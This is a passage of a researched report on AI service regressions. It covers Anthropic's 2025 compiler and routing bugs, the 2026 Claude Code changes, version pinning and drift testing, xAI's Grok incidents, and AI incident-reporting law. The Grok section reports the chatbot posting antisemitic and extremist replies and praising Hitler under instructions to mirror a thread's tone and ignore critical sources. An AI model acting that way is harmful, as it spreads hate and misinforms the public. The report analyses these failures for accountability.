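3. Claude computed the probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to the more precise FP32 because the chip runs them faster. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could now disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out of the ranking.
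4. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed the missing token during greedy decoding, and its engineers added a workaround for that case.
5. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision. They rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.
6. The software also relied on a fast shortcut, approximate top-*k*, to find the most probable tokens. The shortcut should make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. Because of the compiler fault, its answer was sometimes entirely wrong, though this depended on the size of the batch and the way the model was set up. The old workaround had been hiding this. Without it, Claude could lose its best candidate and continue with a worse one.

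The engineers had found one cause of the missing token and wrongly believed it was the only one. The new behaviour came from both the compiler fault and the removal of the workaround, and reversing either would have stopped it. Anthropic first rolled back the new code, then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation it had once rejected as too slow. The investigation showed that the exact version was now only slightly less efficient.

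InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a Hacker News comment in which Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. The criticism is strongest for the compiler fault. Most questions that people ask Claude have no single right answer, but the most probable token can be calculated exactly. A test that compared the shortcut with an exact calculation, over many batch sizes, might have exposed the fault without anyone judging Claude's prose. Anthropic eventually made a similar comparison, using a short program that showed the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

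### Why the tests missed a small fault

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand and tried the change on a small group of users. These checks did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a programming task after choosing a bad token. A fault in a small share of requests also barely changes an average.

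Misrouting a small share of requests can have little effect on the overall failure rate. Anthropic did not publish failure rates, so the 10% and 30% used here are assumed. If 10% of answers normally fail a test, but 30% fail when the request is misrouted, then misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate by 0.8% of the 20-point difference, from 10% to 10.16%.

An engineer who compares answers from before and after a change needs roughly this many in each group:

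*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Share of tested requests that are misrouted | Failure rate | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.16% | About 556,000 |
| 16% | 13.2% | About 1,600 |
| 100% | 30% | About 60 |

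Few evaluations contain half a million answers, so this method was almost certain to miss the fault in early August. By 31 August a fairly large evaluation could have found it, but only if the test requests were routed in the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which would meet that condition.

Only about 60 answers from each kind of server would have been enough if engineers had recorded which kind produced each answer and compared the two (last row of the table), but they would first have had to suspect that the server mattered.

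More complaints also do not always mean that something is wrong. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards rise over time, based on about 1.26 million head-to-head comparisons between model versions that did not change. In both of Anthropic's incidents, however, many of the people complaining were right.

### Investigating without reading conversations

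In 2025, Anthropic's engineers could see that complaints were increasing, but the company's privacy controls often kept them from seeing the prompts and answers they needed to reproduce a fault. They depended on users who pressed the thumbs-down button, used Claude Code's bug-reporting command or posted examples online. These examples were a biased sample because they included only mistakes that users had noticed.

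Giving engineers more access would have helped, but much of what they needed was not in the conversations. To find the routing fault, an investigator needs to know how long each request was, which group of servers handled it and whether the user disliked the answer, but not what the conversation said. For the compiler fault, the investigator needs the type of chip, the software version and the batch size. An operator can reasonably keep these technical records for longer than it keeps conversations, because they reveal much less about the user.

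An operator can also send its own test prompts through every type of server and store the answers, which contain no customer's data. Software can scan for known symptoms, and Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters that runs before new code is released. These methods work poorly on a symptom that nobody has thought of, so somebody then has to read real examples, with the users' permission.

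Business customers can read their own conversations, so their logs are most useful when access to the provider's logs is restricted. If the provider has agreed to keep nothing, the customer may have the only copy of a bad answer. To help the provider trace it, the customer should also store the time, the platform, the settings and the model version that the server returned.

### Three changes to Claude Code

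When complaints increased again in early March 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its servers were working properly. The monitoring it had promised after the 2025 incident may have helped, though the company did not say so. Three changes to the product layer of Claude Code caused the complaints and also affected some of Anthropic's other tools.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default on 4 March, announced this inside the product and later made the setting easier to find. Most users kept the default, and many disliked the result. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

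The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, which gives it the reasons for its previous decisions. Anthropic caches recently used conversations, which makes the next message cheaper and faster to process. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and the whole conversation has to be processed again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back.

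The program instead deleted earlier reasoning on every later turn, so each request kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning for the current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

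On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. The line made Claude Code worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users felt Anthropic's first response had implied nothing was wrong. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing nearly 235,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research and reasoning. The lower effort setting and the deleted reasoning would both be expected to have this effect. Her analysis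 could not separate the two causes, but it gave Anthropic something more specific than a complaint that Claude seemed less intelligent.

### Why reviews and tests missed the reasoning bug

The faulty code passed several reviews by people and by software. It also passed unit tests, tests of the whole program and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **The bug needed an old session.** It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and a typical automated test is over in much less time.
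- **It involved several systems.** The error lay where Claude Code's handling of conversations met the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature. A reviewer who saw only one of these could miss it.
- **Staff were using a different version.** An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce.
- **Another change hid it.** A new way of displaying reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

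Anthropic called old sessions a corner case, but Simon Willison, the developer who had also criticised OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, had 11 of them open when he read the report and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. One heavy user doesn't show how common this was, but a test plan based on how staff work can overlook other ways customers use the product.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, and engineers may ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

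### Testing the prompt line by line

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks before release and found no loss of quality. The later line-by-line ablation revealed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only because the broader set of evaluations included a test on which the limit lowered scores.

A drop of that size is hard to measure. Suppose Claude Code normally completes 70% of tasks and the limit reduces this to 67%. By the same formula as before, an engineer would need about 3,800 attempts with each version of the prompt to detect the drop. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce that number considerably, because some tasks are always easy and others always hard.

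The drop could also have been due to chance, because a company that removes many lines and runs many evaluations will see some scores fall even if nothing is wrong. Anthropic did not publish how many comparisons it made or how much the scores usually vary. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in two models, and removing one line had almost no downside, so acting on the result was reasonable.

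Anthropic wrote that the limit had hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the limit may not have been the only cause. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief after the announced removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the script targeted five different habits and the user reported no controlled comparison.

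Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. More of its staff will use the public version. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period.

### What a fixed model version protects against

A business that builds on a hosted model can usually refer to it by an alias or by a fixed version, often called a pinned version or snapshot. An alias, such as "gpt-4o", can point to a newer model whenever the provider updates it, while a fixed version is meant to stay the same. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats using an alias as a design flaw, because an application's behaviour can then change without any edit to its code. Pinning prevents changes caused by an updated alias, but not other changes.

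| Change | Does pinning prevent it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a newer model | Yes | DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" passed through ten documented releases in 19 months |
| The provider redirects a numbered version | No | Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026 |
| A server fault | No | Claude in August 2025 |
| A new safety filter | No | Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 without changing the weights |
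| A change to the product layer | No | Claude Code in March and April 2026 |
| Retirement of the model | Only until the retirement date | Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 in June 2026 |

The DeepSeek example comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which compared nine providers. All nine offered versioned names, but none let outsiders verify that the model answering them was the one in the provider's published safety tests. The Google and Fable 5 examples come from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). According to that paper, Anthropic makes the firmest promise about fixed versions, but it excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

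Facchini also tested whether a fixed model version behaved the same over time. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked a dated version of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in an invented start-up. Each round collected 5,400 answers to the same set of prompts, which differed only in the founder's name and university. The model's preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French names over White American ones disappeared. Taken together, nine such effects changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005), though none of them passed the strictest test alone.

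A repeat after five weeks showed no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the software had not recorded the version name returned by OpenAI's servers in 2025, which leaves some doubt about which model answered. It is also impossible to tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed the model, the servers or something else.

Other evidence suggests that abrupt changes are uncommon at some providers. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted model services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. They counted only large, sudden shifts, so they could have missed gradual changes, and they did not monitor Anthropic. Nearly all the suspected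 changes involved models with public weights, which many companies host. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when the researchers asked.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same version and procedure, and attributed the change to a silent update. The report deserves caution because they had only eight runs from each month, and all eight June runs gave exactly zero, which could also result from an error in the test software.

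### What customers can test

Customers can begin by regularly repeating tasks from their own work that have a clear right answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends managing a hosted model like any other software that a product depends on, with tests before each update. This lets a customer postpone a move to a new version. Regular tests may also reveal silent changes, which customers cannot postpone.

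The customer must first measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which two model versions gave a different answer to a repeated question 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The size of the change a customer can detect also depends on the number of runs. If the normal failure rate is 10%, a customer with about 1,000 runs before and after a change can reliably detect a rise to 14%, but would almost certainly miss the routing fault of early August 2025.

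An overall score can also hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several parts of one model's bias in June and August. One part halved while a closely related one stayed the same, even though the researchers used the same fixed version both times. Separate scores for accuracy, format, refusals and length are therefore more useful to a customer than an average.

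Cheaper tests can show that something has changed, but not whether it became worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. In greedy decoding, even a tiny change to the model can change which of the two it outputs. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the host Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. Hourly checks would have cost about 50 cents per service per year.

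Customers cannot run that test in the same form on the newest Claude models because it requires setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that recent models reject any setting but the default and that the API version of October 2026 removed the option.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could work with default settings. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and compares the spread of answers with an earlier sample. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new server software or a less precise number format at the next check. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. But the early routing fault affected 0.8%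 of requests, which would be only about six of the 800, so this method would probably have missed it too.

Comparing routes to the same model can help locate a fault. In late August 2025, a customer who ran the same tests directly and through Bedrock might have seen a difference, because the faults mostly did not affect Bedrock. In 2026, a customer could have given the same task to Claude Code and to the same model through the programming interface. Better results from the interface would have suggested that the fault was in the product layer. Customers can also specify settings such as reasoning effort instead of accepting the default, which would probably have prevented the change of 4 March from affecting them.

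These checks matter most for automated work. A person using Claude Code can notice a bad answer and correct it, but a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that in an automated process the damage may not surface until three tasks later. Reddit users also complained that Claude Code passes some work to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. A company that has pinned Opus may get part of its work from another model.

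Providers' contracts may restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses against competing products that might cover it. Providers are unlikely to enforce these terms against a customer that privately tests its own application, but a customer that plans to publish a comparison should read them first.

### What notice providers promise

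Providers mainly promise notice of a model's retirement. In October 2026 Facchini compared the policies of five developers and one host with what they had done. The table shows the usual minimum notice for generally available models. Anthropic's example comes from its own list of retirements.

| Provider | Promised notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for GPT-4.1 |
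| Mistral | Six months | Three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | About three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice that their policies promise. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason. These promises are in documentation that the providers can edit at any time. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, and every contract reserved the provider's right to change or end the service. A customer that needs a firmer commitment would have to negotiate one.

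Before Anthropic retires a model, it emails customers who use that model directly through its programming interface. It tells customers on cloud platforms to check which retirement dates apply to them, because Amazon and Google set their own for some services. Anthropic also promises an email when it changes its commercial terms or usage policy.

Neither kind of email would have warned customers about a load-balancing change or a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. Providers' public change logs are not a reliable substitute. Eight of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's comparison kept one, but at most four used it to record changes in how existing versions behaved. After the 2026 incident, one Hacker News commenter asked Anthropic to at least tell users when a system prompt changes. Anthropic set up an account on X to explain its product decisions but did not promise to announce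 every prompt change.

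## Grok in 2025: extremist posts and a disputed explanation

In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, twice posted extremist material that xAI said it had not intended. In May it kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects, and in July it praised Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed the May posts on an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and the July posts on a code update that brought back old instructions. As in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, only the company has given an account of the cause, but this time some of the outside evidence is hard to reconcile with that account.

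Both incidents involved the version of Grok that replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when somebody types "@grok" in a post.

### The unauthorised edit in May

In mid-May, X users who asked Grok about baseball, animals or taxes got replies about white South Africans. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and received an answer that never mentioned baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers.

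Grok's behaviour suggested a change to the system prompt even before xAI explained it. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial said it is hard to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly, but a company could try to force it by changing the system prompt. Such a change would also explain why Grok brought up "white genocide" everywhere.

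On 15 May xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users had found a similar change in February, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had added the instruction believing it would help, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

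xAI now promised that employees would not be able to change the prompt without review. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could inspect them.

### xAI's account of July

On 8 July Grok linked Jewish surnames to political extremism, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with a supposed enemy, and endorsed methods he had used in the Holocaust. In some cases it referred to Nazism without being prompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

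xAI published its explanation late on 11 July. *Groks instructies*, an undated web page, reproduces the statement, which gives this sequence:

1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, meaning code that runs at an earlier stage than the bot itself.
2. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use.
3. Some of these instructions made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.
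4. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate.
5. At about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update, xAI switched the bot off on X.

xAI used ablations to find out which instructions mattered, and named three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to match the tone of a thread when it should have refused, and to reinforce any hate speech already there. The problem could also feed on itself, since each of Grok's replies became part of the thread.

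The mechanism is plausible, but xAI did not publish how often Grok gave hateful replies with all the instructions in place or with one removed. Repeating the ablations would also require the exact wording of the instructions, and xAI quoted some of it inconsistently.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" and said that none of its other services were affected. By this account the fault was in the product layer, like the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The review that xAI had promised in May covered edits to the prompt, so it may not have covered a code update that changed the instructions indirectly.

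### What had changed before the update

The code update was not the only recent change to Grok.

| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 June | Musk asks X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training Grok |
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 4 to 6 July | xAI adds two published instructions: to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
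| 7 July, 11 p.m. | The upstream update restores the old instructions |
| 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches the bot off |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| 15 July | xAI restores the published instruction about politically incorrect claims, which it had removed after the incident |

Some of Grok's antisemitic posts seem to predate the upstream update. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* dates the discovery of Grok's antisemitic posts to the weekend of 5 and 6 July. Thezvi's blog post *No, Grok, No* reproduces an exchange in which Grok made insinuations about Jews in Hollywood, and places it before the worst posts. If these dates are right, the restored instructions cannot have caused the earliest posts, though they may explain why Grok became much more extreme on 8 July.

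Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about Grok's new politics on the morning of 8 July. The published instruction about politically incorrect claims was an obvious possible cause, but thezvi was confident that it would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Thezvi's blog post also quotes Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, as saying that xAI had made a much larger change two days earlier, when it removed advice to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. A bot that trusted X posts more would be easier to mislead.

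There is better evidence that the published line was not enough by itself to cause the posts. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting political bias, reproduces a later system prompt for Grok 4 that contains the same line. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports no second outbreak after xAI restored it. But Grok 4 was a different model, and its prompt also included an instruction to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok. The line could still have contributed in July, when the bot had no such instruction.

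Musk's remark that Grok was "too eager to please" fits more than one explanation, since either the restored instructions or its training could have made it too compliant. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who once worked at Twitter, thought users had probably manipulated Grok to some extent, but that this did not explain all the posts. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he argued that a change in training was more likely than a change to the system prompt. He spoke before xAI disclosed the restored instructions, so his doubts concerned the published line.

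xAI's own first statement also mentioned training. On the evening of 8 July it said that users' reports helped it to "update the model where training could be improved", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The company may simply have written this before it knew the cause. Three days later it said the model was not involved, without explaining the difference.

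### What outsiders could test

The New York Times ran the most systematic outside test. According to The Decoder, its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named the left when given the early July prompt. With the 11 July prompt, its answers were further right on more than half of the questions. Without these prompts, Grok's answers were much more neutral.

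This is good evidence that a few sentences can change Grok's politics without retraining. It is much weaker evidence about the Hitler posts, because the reporters asked survey questions and did not replay the threads in which those posts appeared. Even the supposedly unprompted Grok may have received instructions from the interface, since the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists "injected prefix prompts" among those xAI uses there.

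In July, users compared the public Grok bot with the private version, which people use in its own tab. According to thezvi, all reports were that the private version behaved normally while the public bot did not. If both ran the same model, the fault must have been outside the model, as xAI said.

In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Walls suggests that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. He points out that the bot on X had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4, after its launch, looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. This is suggestive at best, because an instruction or a search result could also make a bot speak as Musk.

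Screenshots of the posts are poor evidence of the cause. People share the most shocking replies, so a collection of screenshots does not show how common such replies were. Users can also hide instructions in a message, so the visible post may not show everything the model received. The bot's own explanations, such as its 8 July statement that "an earlier model iteration" was to blame, are also poor evidence, because a language model's output is not a reliable record of how its developer changed it.

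### How the prompt and the model can both be causes

The restored instructions may have been what changed on 7 July, but the model's weights still produced the replies, and another model given the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler. xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model could be correct if it meant that nobody had changed the weights that night, but not if it meant that the weights played no part.

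Earlier training may have left Grok easier to push in this direction. CBS News describes a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had told the people helping to train Grok to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Some commentators also suspected that xAI had trained Grok on the replies to Musk's request of 21 June. Read points out that retraining is expensive, and thinks that a badly worded prompt and new training data probably both contributed.

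xAI could separate these causes by replaying the threads from 8 July with different combinations of model and instructions:

| Model | Without the restored instructions | With the restored instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The one the bot used in June | Baseline | Hateful replies would show that the instructions were enough without new weights |
| The one the bot used on 8 July | Hateful replies would show that new weights or another change was enough | Should reproduce the incident |
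| Another company's model | Comparison baseline | Refusals would suggest that Grok's training gave it too little protection |

If only the July model with the restored instructions produced hateful replies, both the model and the instructions were necessary to cause the incident. If the bot used the same weights in June and July, the first two rows would give the same results, which would support xAI's account. The company would have to run each combination many times, keep the rest of the prompt and the search results fixed, and then repeat the test with and without the published line about politically incorrect claims.

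xAI did replay posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, but only to confirm that its fix worked. It did not say which model it used. This matters because it launched Grok 4 on 9 July, between the shutdown and the bot's return. If the bot came back with a new model, the improvement could have come from the model, the deleted instructions or both.

Outsiders can run part of the test because xAI has published the restored instructions, but they do not have the weights the bot used in July or a record of everything it received. No outside investigator has reported checking xAI's explanation against the company's logs.

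### Whether publishing the prompts worked

In July xAI said it had deleted the restored instructions, rebuilt the system that handled them, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt, which is the only one of these measures that outsiders can check.

xAI's published prompts had already failed to reveal the July fault. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of these prompts and did not find the line about offending politically correct people. Either xAI had retired the line before it began publishing prompts in May, or the published record was incomplete. Willison also noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended that it automatically publish each new prompt when deploying it.

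Even that might not have been enough, because the upstream code added its instructions separately, so an up-to-date copy of the main prompt could have left them out. A more useful safeguard would be for the software to compare the complete text the model is about to receive with an approved version and raise an alarm if the instructions differ.

For a few months, xAI's published prompts helped outsiders follow its changes. On 15 July 2025 the company explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a meme about the name the bot had given itself a week earlier. xAI edited the prompt in response, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact change. By November the published collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and other uses. The Future of Life Institute found no such disclosure by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

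xAI had committed to keeping the collection up to date, but seems to have stopped. In August 2026 xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, although the company had updated other projects there that same month. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, had already listed it as inactive in the spring. It is possible that no prompt changed in those nine months, but xAI had changed its prompts several times in July 2025 alone. In the summer of 2026 the company did publish the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the system prompt, as Willison reported. That does not help anyone to check the bot on X.

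### What the authorities did

Turkey acted first, over Grok's insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan rather than its antisemitic posts. The Times of Israel's *EU says taking Musk’s AI chatbot’s antisemitism extremely seriously* reports that insulting the president is a crime in Turkey and that a court banned the insulting posts. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* instead describes the order as a ban on Grok itself, the country's first ban on an AI tool.

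On 9 July Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. These extra duties apply to the platform, not to a model's developer. The Commission could still act because Grok is part of X, which it had already designated as very large, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025).

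According to Swindle's *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (2025), the Commission called xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July. On 19 September it sent X a formal request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission press release carried by IT-Online. X's answers are not public. The Commission contacted X again in November about hate speech from Grok, and Regnier called the output "appalling", according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025).

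Some members of the US Congress wrote to Musk about the July posts, but companies are not obliged to answer letters from individual members. The US military signed a contract with xAI the same week as the Commission's meeting.

The European case became a formal investigation only after a separate scandal in which Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of deepfakes*. The order should also protect any records from July 2025 that X still had.

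On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. The announcement mentions the images but not the antisemitic posts, although its wording covers illegal content in general. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the provisions at issue as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2).

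The Commission is also asking whether X sent it a special risk assessment before introducing Grok functions with a "critical impact" on the platform's risks. This duty comes closest, of those in the case, to a rule about updates. X could argue that a change to upstream code, or one new sentence in a prompt, is too small to require an assessment, though the events of July suggest that such a change can have serious effects.

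The investigation had produced no decision by 3 December 2026. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches of the DSA. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan presumably relates to the earlier breaches, since there is no finding on Grok.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA assesses Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included the chatbot because it is either part of the platform or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X will have to assess Grok's risks every year, separately from the AI Act's reporting duties.

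## Reporting duties under AI and medical device law

The European Commission could question X about Grok because EU law gives it power over very large platforms. Laws on AI itself go further and require companies to report certain incidents without being asked. The EU's law covers "serious incidents", and the laws of three US states cover "critical safety incidents". Both terms are defined mainly by severe harm, so they leave out most of the behaviour in the car and chatbot cases. US medical device law is broader and includes malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone.

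| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | The clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The national market surveillance authority | Immediately once a causal link is likely, and within 2 to 15 days in any event | Becomes aware of the incident |
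| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
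| US medical device rules | Manufacturers | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Has information suggesting that its device may have played a part |

The three state laws also set a 24-hour limit for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These reports go to a suitable police or public safety agency.

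### The EU duty for the most powerful models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider is an organisation that develops or commissions a model and markets it under its own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, since 2 August 2025 these providers have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI.

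The definition is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. An incident or malfunction counts as serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights,
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots because they mostly cause harm through what people do after reading an answer. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "serious", and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified the difficulty of judging seriousness uniformly as a key problem.

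Article 55 does not set reporting deadlines in days. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, has similar deadlines.

| What the incident led to | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
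|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Not listed |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several countries |

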